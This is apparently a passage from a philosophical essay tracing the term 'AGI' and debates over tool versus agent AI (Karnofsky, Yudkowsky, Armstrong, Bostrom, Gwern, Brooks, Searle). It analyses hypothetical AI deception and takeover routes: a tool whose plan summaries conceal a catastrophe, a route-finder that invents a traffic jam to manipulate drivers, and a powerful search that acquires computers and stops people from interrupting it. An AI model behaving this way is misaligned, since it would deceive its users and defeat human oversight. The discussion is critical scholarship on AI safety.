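The origin of the opposite term, "AGI", is better documented. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

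Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using to mean nearly the same thing as AGI. First, its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems and a poor description of a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. Kurzweil avoided this by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the mismatch. Second, Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning.

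Goertzel thus saw the clash of meanings that Kurzweil had passed over, but he describes Searle's strong AI inaccurately, as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. Searle's definition is about programs. Under his definition, a computer that runs the right program thinks even if it has no screen or speaker, while the behavioural version gives no grounds for assuming that it has a mind, because it shows no behaviour. If a creature made of unknown material talked like a person, the behavioural version would credit it with a mind, but Searle's strong AI would imply nothing about it until someone found out whether it runs a program.

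In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this kind of work had never had a name and that they were giving it one. Histories have repeated the claim. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI a very short history* (2024), for example, dates the coinage to 2007. But Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on future weapons, as Goertzel learned some years after choosing the book's title.

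### What the founders added to breadth

The founders of AGI replaced "strong", a word Searle had tied to the mind, with "general", which describes breadth. The new term alone would have separated breadth from mind, but their explanations of it brought the mind back in and added goal pursuit. The table sorts phrases from the 2007 talk and from the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the property each one introduces.

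| Text | Phrase | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Narrow programs "just do one particular thing" | Breadth |
| Talk | They lack "reflective awareness" | Mind |
| Talk | They lack "understanding of context" | Mind or breadth, depending on the sense of "understanding" |
| Talk | AGI "solves more than one problem" | Breadth |
| Talk | It achieves its goals "autonomously and proactively" | Goal pursuit |
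| Talk | AIs "may not want to be our tools" | Mind and goal pursuit |
| Chapter | AGI solves problems "in a variety of different domains" | Breadth |
| Chapter | It "controls itself autonomously" | Goal pursuit |
| Chapter | It has its own "thoughts, worries, feelings" | Mind |

Goertzel's examples in the talk show that goal pursuit doesn't separate narrow AI from general AI. He names two narrow programs, Deep Blue and the Stanford system that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars. The Stanford car drove itself to the finish but could do nothing else. His examples of AGI also concern breadth. He says an AGI should be able to learn a game from examples and work out the rules, or arrive in a new country and pick up the language and customs. By generality alone, he places AGI between narrow programs and "totally general" intelligence, which the computer scientists Marcus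 Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had studied mathematically and which would need more computing power than the universe contains.

The subject of the talk may explain some of the extra properties. Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* printed it in 2007 as "The Role of AGI in Cybernetic Immortality", and people who hope to live on in machines have good reason to care whether the machines have an inner life.

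In the book chapter, the gap is between the opening and the section on intelligence a few pages later, where Pennachin and Goertzel list what a system with roughly human general intelligence should be able to do. It should solve problems without being tied to one domain, be especially efficient in some domains, and use its general and specialised abilities together. It should also learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new types of problem with experience. The list leaves out the worries and feelings mentioned in the opening. The chapter adds that a system must learn autonomously, but a program could do that by choosing which examples to study next, without having any say in what people do with the results.

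The chapter uses these extra properties to judge older projects. Cyc was a long effort to write down all human common sense as logical statements, so its subject matter was about as broad as possible. Pennachin and Goertzel nonetheless say that it had drifted away from AGI, because its makers had no programme for creating "autonomous, creative interactive intelligence". They call SOAR, a system meant to embody a unified theory of thinking, a "disembodied problem-solving tool" without real autonomy or self-understanding. "Tool" here implies a lack of both, so the word covers two distinctions that Searle and Karnofsky kept separate. Kurzweil judged Cyc by a different standard, writing that once it held a hundred million items of common sense, people's superiority in everyday reasoning might not be so clear.

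Mixing the properties has consequences for the argument about tests. Pennachin and Goertzel hold that passing the Turing test is sufficient for general intelligence, though not necessary. Combine that with their opening description, read as a definition, and a striking conclusion follows:

1. A program that passes the Turing test has general intelligence.
2. A system with general intelligence has its own thoughts, worries and feelings.
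3. So a program that passes the Turing test has feelings.

The argument is valid, but its second line is the linking premise at issue in the dispute with Searle, and the list of abilities doesn't support it. Pennachin and Goertzel also cite the Chinese room as a famous argument against treating the Turing test as sufficient for general intelligence, but Searle's argument was about understanding.

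A charitable reader could take the opening as a description of what AGI researchers were aiming for, since someone may want to build a machine with worries without believing that every general system must have them. The chapter also begins to explain why the properties might occur together. Pennachin and Goertzel argue that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation often differs from the best way to build it as part of a whole. If building a whole mind were the only route to breadth, general systems would tend to be complete minds. Chatbots have since become broad through training on huge amounts of text, so that premise now needs more support than it did in 2007. Later readers did take such descriptions as definitions. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI a very short history* quotes one from the book's introduction that starts with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding".

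### Gubrud's AGI without a mind

The 1997 paper that Goertzel learned about late is Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. According to later writers, Gubrud's definition of advanced artificial general intelligence doesn't require consciousness. He could leave it out because he was worried about an arms race and wanted to know whether machines could do the work that armies and arms factories needed people for.

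*Nanotechnology and International Security* describes the danger if several countries have tiny machines that build copies of themselves, perhaps as often as every fifteen minutes, and then build weapons. With AI equivalent to a human mind in ability, the whole process could run without people. A country that starts one generation of copying later than its rival has half as many machines, and so half the forces, which gives each country a strong reason to start building first. Once the weapons are at sea and in space, close to the other side's, each country also has a reason to strike first, because a surprise attack can succeed before the other side can respond.

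In Gubrud's argument, one of the earliest that AGI is dangerous, governments have the goals and AI makes it easier and faster to act on them. Breadth matters because a system that could run only one kind of factory would leave gaps for people to fill. The argument depends on rival states and a premise about how they behave when they fear falling behind, but it doesn't require AI to have a mind or aims of its own. Anyone who thinks treaties could hold can dispute that premise. Gubrud himself thought arms control might work but would take unprecedented cooperation.

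### Narrow and general on a single scale

The new vocabulary also encouraged people to rank all systems on a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AGI above it and superintelligence at the top. Goertzel liked that "general intelligence" echoed the "g factor" in psychology, the single quantity that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, and he distinguished how general a system's intelligence is from how much intelligence it has.

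Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the single line misdescribes AI, and they use Kurzweil as an example. His narrow AI performs at human levels or better, yet it sits below humans on the line because it does so few things. A higher position therefore sometimes means more skill and sometimes more tasks. Combining the two requires deciding how much each task counts. For example, a chess program might score 100 at chess and 0 at conversation, while a chatbot scores 40 at both. With equal weights, the chess program has the higher total, 50 to 40. If chess counts for only a quarter of the total, the chatbot does, 40 to 25. For this reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard any such weighting as arbitrary.

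Measuring AI against humans doesn't remove the problem, since human abilities are uneven too. We learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic. Kurzweil had noticed that AI developed in an order no human follows, starting with professional skills such as proving theorems and diagnosing disease and only slowly approaching the language of a child. His picture of narrow AI broadening until it reaches the human level fits badly with that observation. A system that began with superhuman skills would still have them when it caught up in conversation, so its abilities would never match a human's.

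The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems with such a mixture "savant systems". She includes chatbots, which surpass people in several ways but have struggled with tasks as simple as counting. To match an ordinary person across the board, a chatbot would have to improve in some respects and get worse in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel endorse her warning that people who expect an AI that acts just like us to arrive before a superintelligence may be caught off guard. The same expectation can make people complacent when an AI makes a single blunder. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for anyone to notice and still make an image classifier mislabel it, and critics have concluded from this that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people just as absurdly.

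Their criticism doesn't rule out every comparison, because a system that is better than another at every task comes out ahead whatever the weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is close to a comparison of this kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system is likely, because they expect machines built so differently from us to remain worse at some things, but this forecast doesn't make the concept incoherent.

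They would drop the labels "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" and treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The more goals and environments this capacity covers, the more general it is. This separates breadth from the single scale, but it makes goals part of the definition of intelligence, much as Goertzel did in his talk. Yet both an agent and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could have this capacity.

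## Karnofsky's 2012 essay: tool and agent as a distinction within general AI

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small research group working on "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI whose goals would make it safe for people. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) assessed the institute as a charity. Its second objection was that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent and never considered whether one could be a tool. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and thought Karnofsky was wrong about tools, but conceded that the institute hadn't clearly answered the point in writing.

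Karnofsky defines tool and agent AI by their instructions. Both use a data set D to score possible actions by some parameter P.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D | Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D |
| Step 2 | Summarise the result for the user: what A is, what it would lead to on the way, which other actions score well | Carry out A |

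His example of a tool is Google Maps. Suppose a driver asks it for a route to the airport. D is the road map and current traffic, and P is how quickly a route gets her there. The program estimates 32 minutes by motorway, 38 by the ring road and 50 through town, then draws the motorway route and lists the others. She can exclude motorways and get a new answer, or ignore the suggestions.

A self-driving car calculates a route as Google Maps does, but then drives it. If the motorway closed a minute ago and the data don't show it yet, a driver using Google Maps who heard the news on the radio can take the ring road, while the self-driving car heads for the motorway. Karnofsky had made this contrast a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He remarked that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you manage to connect the two, which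 he thought neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

The safety claim rests on the second step. In the part of the essay that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky says that neither step of the tool's procedure is an instruction to maximise anything. The program works out what would maximise P and then reports it. He grants that any behaviour can be described after the fact as maximising something, but says that no such quantity drives Google Maps, so nothing would lead it to trick its user. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he considers that an error, not a deception. He calls it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something.

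### A tool that is also general

Karnofsky's examples, Google Maps and the driverless car, are both narrow AI, but he applied the distinction between tool and agent to general AI as well. His subject is what he calls tool-AGI, a system with general ability that runs in "tool mode". He thought it could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than the same AGI in agent mode, and that it might even help people work out how to make agents safe.

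At one point Karnofsky writes of a "strong tool-AGI", where "strong" seems to mean only highly capable. The phrase would look like a contradiction to someone who has merged the three distinctions, treating strong, general and agent AI as one category and weak, narrow and tool AI as the other. At least one reader in the discussion that followed wondered whether tool AI was just another name for narrow AI.

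Karnofsky also found other writers merging general AI with agents by definition. He quotes a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, recommended to him by the institute's supporters, which says that to call a system an artificial intelligence is to say that it has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. On that definition a tool-AGI isn't AI, but this doesn't settle whether someone could build one. Bostrom's earlier essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave a reason for treating general AI as an agent. Bostrom allowed that specialised superintelligences might be feasible, but thought a general one would be capable of independent initiative and of making its own plans, and so was better seen as an autonomous agent. Karnofsky's tool can also make plans, but it counts as a tool because it shows them to someone.

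Why expect AGI to take this form? Karnofsky's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Practically all software so far can run as a tool, and usually does.
2. Software keeps overtaking people in new domains.
3. So our default picture should be that AGI will work as a tool too.

Karnofsky adds, with less confidence, that intelligence seems to involve considering several actions and scoring each before taking any of them. If programmers can separate the scoring from the acting, they can build a system that scores actions without taking them.

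Karnofsky had already answered three objections. Some people told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. He thought a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the data set D is fixed in advance, and that a tool that needs more data can report this and explain why. The last objection was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky didn't deny this, but said it called for security measures against reckless people, who would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness even if one were available.

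### Displaying a plan is harder than it sounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had once supplied the link between capability and goal pursuit that Karnofsky was asking for. He had written that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because picking a good answer out of all the possible ones takes a powerful process of optimisation. Karnofsky quoted this argument and found it vague, since Google Maps also picks good answers out of a great many.

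Yudkowsky disagreed with the essay in a reply later in 2012. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum post that reopened the question, summarizes his reply as two claims, that tool AI is not trivial to build and that it is not the obvious way to develop AGI.

Yudkowsky's first claim is that Karnofsky's sketch leaves out the parts that are hard to build. In the exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky had written a few lines of pseudocode that ran through all possible actions, predicted the outcome of each, and reported the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps can't check every route and has to search cleverly, and the search is far harder for general problems. It took about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A planner that could beat that record would have to invent new algorithms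 for itself. Yudkowsky counted four parts of the tool that nobody knew how to build: one to grasp what the user wants, one to model the world, one to search for plans, and one to explain the result. An agent needs most of the same parts, so a tool-builder would have to hire the people who know how to make an agent safe.

Yudkowsky accepts the distinction here and offers no argument that generality leads to agency. But he denies that having a person approve plans removes most of the danger. He admits that he had tried to say precisely what human "approval" achieves and hadn't got far.

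The hardest part of a tool AI's job is explaining its recommendations. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions, which a person could only follow in summary. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) argues that producing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. A superintelligent plan might be a long list of emails and commands that no one could judge directly, so people would have to rely on the summary. If a summary counts as good when people later agree that it was, a plan could score well even if its summary misdescribed a catastrophe, as long as the plan also changed the minds of the people it affected. People also couldn't check which of two summaries was more accurate, because they couldn't read the plans behind them.

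Whether Karnofsky's tool would do this depends on an ambiguity in step 1, which a reader pointed out in the comments on the reposted objection. The program has to predict what follows from an action, but which action? Let T be the travel time to the airport. A route-finder could choose the route A with the lowest value of either

E(T | the driver takes A)

or

E(T | the screen shows A)

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose that half of all drivers distrust the motorway and, when the screen recommends it, go through town instead. Everybody accepts the ring road. By the first formula the motorway wins, 32 minutes to 38. By the second it averages 41 minutes, because half the drivers take 50, and the ring road wins. A program of the second sort does better still if it invents a traffic jam in town. It is an agent whose actions are pictures on a screen, much like the oracle that Genewein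 and colleagues describe, which profits from influencing its users.

Armstrong's scheming tool follows the second formula, while Karnofsky's description fits the first. One of Armstrong's readers objected on these grounds that a tool only reports which plans would maximise P, and doesn't try to produce the output that maximises it. I think the objection is right about the definition, but a builder has to make sure the finished system follows the first formula, and training on people's reactions pushes it towards the second. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, notes that the people OpenAI hired to rate answers from GPT-3 and GPT-4 easily fell for fluent but wrong ones. Rewarding answers that people approve of is a step away from plain reporting, though it isn't the same as rewarding effects on the world.

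### Whether a powerful search becomes an agent

Bostrom devoted part of chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014) to the proposal. He compares tools with oracles and with two other designs: genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue broad aims without waiting. He sees why ordinary software is an appealing model, since a spreadsheet would not take over the world if it were made more capable. But ordinary software often fails, and the failures are survivable because the programs are weak. If that weakness is what protects us, ordinary software is a poor model for a very powerful system.

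Bostrom thinks people could not keep to narrow programs, one for each job, because there are too many jobs and they keep changing. Eric Drexler later defended something close to the narrow-program approach. For tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, a developer states what counts as success and lets the machine search for a way to achieve it. Bostrom sees two dangers in this once the search is powerful and general.

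One danger is that the search finds something that meets the stated test in a way no one intended. He describes an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor such circuits normally need. The program produced a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. This did no harm, but a superintelligent plan with this kind of flaw would have the same result whether a person or the machine carried it out. The danger doesn't require the tool to become an agent, so it is an objection to the claim that an AI is safe because it is a tool.

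The other danger does supply a link to agency:

1. A tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent needs a very powerful search.
2. A very powerful search may plan how to conduct itself: where to look, what data to gather, how much computing power to use.
3. Such a plan may include actions in the outside world, such as acquiring more computers or stopping people from interrupting.
4. So a tool of this kind may start to behave as an agent.

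Bostrom thus accepts the distinction but doubts that a sufficiently capable general system would remain a tool. The argument is valid as a claim about what may happen. Its weakest point is the third premise, because a plan to acquire computers does nothing unless the program can carry it out. A search with fixed memory, a fixed number of steps and no connection to anything else can't leave the machine, however well it manages itself. Karnofsky's fixed D is a limit of this sort. Bostrom could answer that a search under tight limits finds worse plans, and that its owners would be tempted to loosen the limits, but that is a premise about the owners' behavior. The oscillator is good evidence that a search can find unintended solutions, but it doesn't show a search acquiring aims.

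The premise also depends on the kind of search. In *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant says he can pause a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and predict exactly what it will do next, though not its final answer. He expects agents to emerge only inside searches that people can't inspect, such as those that use neural networks. Today's general systems are neural networks, so this reassurance doesn't apply to them.

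Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent deliberately, with its values stored where programmers can inspect them. This requires a clean separation between the agent's values and its beliefs, which language models don't have.

### Why people would turn tools into agents

Gwern accepts Karnofsky's distinction too, but argues that agents will outcompete tools. His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the time each decision takes, no improvement to the machine can speed up the process by more than a factor of 1/h. For example, if a trading program takes one second to recommend a trade and a person takes one second to approve it, even an infinitely fast program would only halve the total time. So the better the tool becomes, the more its owner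 gains by removing the person.

Gwern illustrates this with "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and the person chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help prepare the openings. Gwern thinks the same pressure applies wherever people want a result, as when they ask for directions because they want to get to the airport.

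This premise links usefulness to agency, and it describes a tendency. Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of a disaster may slow or stop the shift. Yudkowsky had made a related point against Karnofsky's claim that most software advises people. A computer doesn't ask permission to move data around in its memory, a car doesn't suggest that its driver apply stability control, and factory robots don't advise workers where to put their arms. We overlook such software because it doesn't talk to us. These examples weaken Karnofsky's first premise, but they are all narrow systems, so they give little evidence about general ones.

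Neither argument shows that an AGI in tool mode would be dangerous, and Karnofsky had allowed that people might race to build agents. But Gwern adds that people who supervise a good program lose the skill to check it and start to approve whatever it recommends, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation without looking. This matters for safety because a tool is only safer than an agent if the person using it sometimes rejects its recommendations.

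Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. His proof, which he calls trivial, is that an agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Acting also helps an agent learn. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that never appeared in those games.

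Gwern uses "agent" more broadly than Karnofsky, and treats a network as acting when it chooses which part of its input to concentrate on or how long to keep computing. A translation program makes such choices but only displays a translation, so it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Self-play does involve acting, but on a simulated board during training, and someone could train a system that way and then use it only for advice. So the argument about intelligence gives a reason to expect AI that developers have trained by letting it act, and a weaker reason to expect AI that acts once people are using it.

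YouTube is a harder case for Karnofsky. According to Gwern, it replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that learned from rewards and took account of the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it the site's biggest launch improvement in two years, and said that the system could lead users towards "a different state". Both versions only display a list, and the viewer chooses what to click. But the company had moved from something like the first route-finding formula to the second. Commercial pressure can therefore make a system more of an agent without enabling it to take any new actions.

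### Where the tool ends

Karnofsky knew that the same program could be a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its candidate answers with a score beside each. In the 2011 exchange, Tallinn warned that an oracle could be connected to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, which would query the oracle for an action, carry it out, and repeat. His example was a master program that keeps querying the oracle for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an oracle would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to seize power.

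Members of the *Superintelligence* reading group disagreed about whether tools and agents really differ if a few lines of code can turn one into the other. One thought that the difference mostly vanishes when you press the start button on the tool. Another answered that a tool always waits and does nothing by default. That answer fits Google Maps better than a spam filter, which sorts every message as it arrives without anyone asking. *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, separates goal-directedness (how far a system acts on preferences rather than following rules) from oversight (how much say people keep in what it does). Karnofsky's distinction treats the two together. A spam filter follows rules but deletes mail unsupervised, so it resembles his tool in goal-directedness and his agent in oversight.

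The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. Gwern asks whether Google Maps, the model for the tool idea, is really a tool. The route-finder on the phone only displays directions, but when thousands of drivers follow the same ones, traffic changes, sometimes for the worse, because routes that are quickest for each driver can slow everybody down. Google also gets data back from those drivers, and Gwern assumes that the company constantly tests variations of the app to increase use. He suggests that the whole service has become an agent with a hidden goal. This is defensible under the definition of Kenton and colleagues if Google's engineers and experiments count as part of the service, since the service would then adapt if its directions had different effects. The route-finder alone does not meet the definition because it would not adapt.

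Builders of language-model systems also have to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) assigns whatever the agent can't modify to the environment, so a working memory that it can edit is part of the agent. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) counts databases and other programs that a model calls on as parts of the agent, but grants that one could also treat them as part of its environment. When a language model is connected to a web browser, on a narrow view the model only writes text and the browser acts, while on a wide view the two are one system that books flights.

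The distinction between tool and agent is still meaningful, and it is usually clear which term applies once someone has specified the system and the actions they mean. For safety, it makes sense to check whether a person can still refuse after the calculation and before it affects the world. The airport driver can, and the passenger in the driverless car mostly can't. A person who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour could refuse in principle, but it is unclear whether they could in practice, and defining the terms better wouldn't settle that.

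### The 2012 prediction after chat assistants

General language models reached the public mainly as tools. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses almost Karnofsky's terms to describe the programs that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Students used them for essays and companies for advertising images, and a person remained largely in control. Karnofsky was therefore right that a system can be general without acting for itself, at least to the degree that these models are general. People who set a higher bar for AGI can say that his forecast about it is still open.

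One of Yudkowsky's four missing parts also turned out to be easier than he feared. In the 2023 discussion of the prediction, a participant recalled a 2017 story by the institute's researchers about an AI that follows an order to fill a cauldron so literally that it causes a disaster. ChatGPT mostly understands such requests as people mean them, because it learned from human writing. The participant didn't claim that this ruled out deception or the pursuit of power, and it is little evidence about far more capable systems.

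The same discussion favoured Gwern on whether tools would remain the default. One commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI, but observed that developers were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could, to make money. By January 2025 *Governing AI Agents* was contrasting tools with "actors" that accomplish complex goals on people's behalf, though it judged that agents couldn't yet carry out long series of actions independently. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes how developers build agents by coupling a general model with an "execution loop" that observes, plans, acts, checks the outcome and repeats. This loop is Tallinn's master program, and companies now sell the same kind of model both as an assistant that answers questions and as an agent that does the work.

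Karnofsky's view that calculation and execution are separable has held up rather well. He took it as a reason to expect tools, since programmers could always leave out the execution. But it also means that anyone can add execution to a tool, and there was demand for that.

Chat assistants also lack the feature Karnofsky valued most. His tool would show its scored options and give a transparent view of its reasoning. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, and if the user asks why, it writes more text. It is a tool in the sense that a person does the acting, but that person can't see the calculation. Yudkowsky and Armstrong feared this would happen because the reasoning would be too vast to summarise, whereas with a language model there is no list of options to summarise.

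The vocabulary has since shifted so much that the forecast is becoming hard to state. In work on language models, "tools" now usually means the search engines, databases and code runners that a model can call, and a system that has them is typically an agent. Karnofsky used "tool" for a system that is not an agent. "Agent" is also used more broadly now. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) criticizes the word's use for all sorts of pipelines built around a language model. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) adopts a minimal definition on which any component that takes a prompt and returns a response is an AI agent, with or without access to tools. Under that definition, both a chatbot that only answers questions and a tool-AGI are agents.

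## Brooks and Searle against Bostrom, 2014: from no mind to no danger

Karnofsky and Bostrom disagreed about whether a very capable general system would stay a tool, but neither based his argument on whether it had a mind. Searle and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, did so when they criticized Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the autumn of 2014. Both told the public not to worry, because machines lack something that malice requires.

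Much of that public probably knew Bostrom's argument only second-hand, through remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The institute that Karnofsky had assessed, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered an online debate about those remarks in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), which suggested that some participants had not yet had time to read Bostrom's book. In MIRI's summary, Bostrom argues that developers will keep making AI better at planning and scientific reasoning because both are useful, whether or not they ever build anything with feelings. A system that plans well enough may then reach its goals in ways nobody foresaw, and treat people as resources or competition.

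### Brooks on malevolent machines

Brooks published his reply on his company's website, and the robotics site Robohub reposted it as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Written out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Recent advances let machines sort inputs into classes and fit curves to data, which is only part of intelligence.
2. These advances give a machine no intent, no overarching goals and little understanding of the world.
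3. A malevolent AI would need intent, and an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour.
4. So malevolent AI would take "sentient volitional intelligence", which is probably centuries away.
5. An AI that is not malevolent is not a threat.
6. So for the next few hundred years AI will be a tool and not a threat.

Brooks never states the fifth line, but the claim in his title doesn't follow without it. The phrase in the fourth line joins all three properties. "Sentient" refers to having a mind, "volitional" to pursuing goals, and "intelligence" here to the broad human kind, not the single skill of classifying images. If the three always came together, Brooks would only need to show that one of them was far off.

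Brooks's own example shows the difference between two kinds of volition. He writes that the Roomba may have "the most volition and intention of any robots out there". It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and circles a dirty patch until its acoustic sensors detect less dirt in the airflow. It cannot tell a person from any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house. Brooks contrasts it with robots whose human operators supply "the second by second volition". Volition in this sense means choosing the next step, which is close to Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Malevolence requires another kind of volition, an intention to hurt someone. An argument that this second kind is centuries away doesn't apply to the first, which vacuum cleaners on sale in 2014 already had.

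Brooks also uses "tool" more loosely than Karnofsky's essay does. He thinks that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years, and that robots using it "will be useful tools". Such a robot would move around and act by itself, so Karnofsky would call it an agent. Brooks means that it would be useful to its owner. In a later video, which The Robot Report quotes, he put the argument more briefly, covering mind, breadth and acting without a premise to connect them: "None of our AI systems have any intentionality. They're all very narrow tools".

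Brooks's robots are also evidence against the unstated premise that only malevolent machines are threats. The Roomba has triply redundant sensors to keep it from falling down stairs. Baxter, a factory robot made by his later company, stops and backs away when it collides with a person. Engineers add these features because a moving machine can hurt people without malice.

A fairer reading takes "threat" to mean a machine that could defeat humanity, not just injure a factory worker. Brooks argues separately that, to succeed, a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and enough understanding of human beings to outwit them. These requirements concern breadth and capability, and would apply equally to a machine with no malice. Bostrom could accept most of them, since he worries about a machine that meets them. Their remaining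 disagreement is about when such a machine could exist.

Brooks had evidence for this. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and he credited that success more to mathematical work on stalling than to faster computers. After twenty years, Cyc, the project to write down common sense, had not given any AI system even a simple understanding of the world, despite Kurzweil's high hopes for it. Nobody had simulated the brain of a simple worm well enough to produce all its behaviour.

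But he also cites a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than amateurs and that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. He concludes that nobody knows when it will arrive, then says it will probably take centuries. Kaj Sotala, who wrote the study with Stuart Armstrong, pointed out that the two statements are inconsistent. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published in January 2015, makes the same criticism with a comparison to flight. In 1850 a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that aeroplanes were 60 years away, but had no grounds for saying they were centuries away.

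MIRI thought Brooks had mistaken Bostrom for a follower of Kurzweil. Bostrom was in fact more cautious about timing than the AI researchers in a 2013 survey, whose median answer gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2050. He thought they had put too little probability on it not arriving until 2075 or 2100. He wanted to start safety work early because making such a system safe might take longer than building it. MIRI notes that if AGI is 200 years away and safe AGI is 250, the distance is little comfort.

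Brooks's essay has aged badly as a forecast. Broad systems arrived far sooner than he expected, through the deep learning he thought insufficient, although people still dispute whether chatbots understand the world in his sense. Even so, it was better to ask whether a system is broad and skilled enough to do great harm than whether it is sentient.

### Searle on motivation

Searle's review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, appeared in The New York Review of Books on 9 October 2014 and covered *Superintelligence* and *The 4th Revolution* by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Searle had used the Chinese room to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. In the review he makes a different argument, that a machine does not, strictly speaking, even compute.

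*Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a post on the blog New Savanna, reproduces the central passages. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations. When a person adds 2 and 2, Searle says, the addition happens whatever anyone else thinks about it. The electrical changes in a pocket calculator are just as real, but they count as addition only because some conscious being can interpret them that way. In his terms, the electrical changes are observer-independent and the computation is observer-relative. Money is also observer-relative, since a banknote would be only paper if nobody treated it as money.

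From there he goes on to Bostrom:

1. What happens in a machine is computation only relative to conscious beings who can interpret it.
2. So computing does not make a machine conscious.
3. Without consciousness there is no real motivation.
4. Without real motivation there is no agency, so a computer cannot set out on its own to destroy us.
5. So superintelligent computers that rise up and kill us are "not a real danger".

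The word "motivation" means different things in the third line and the last. In the third line it is a state of a conscious being, such as wanting revenge. If Searle is right about minds, a computer never has such a state. But to rule out the danger, the computer would also have to lack motivation in the broader sense of anything that steers its behaviour towards one result and away from others. Computers plainly have motivation in this sense. A guided missile, for example, corrects its course towards its target without wanting to hit it.

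"On its own" also has two meanings. It can mean "out of its own desires", which requires a mind, or "without anyone directing it at the time", as when a Roomba cleans on a schedule.

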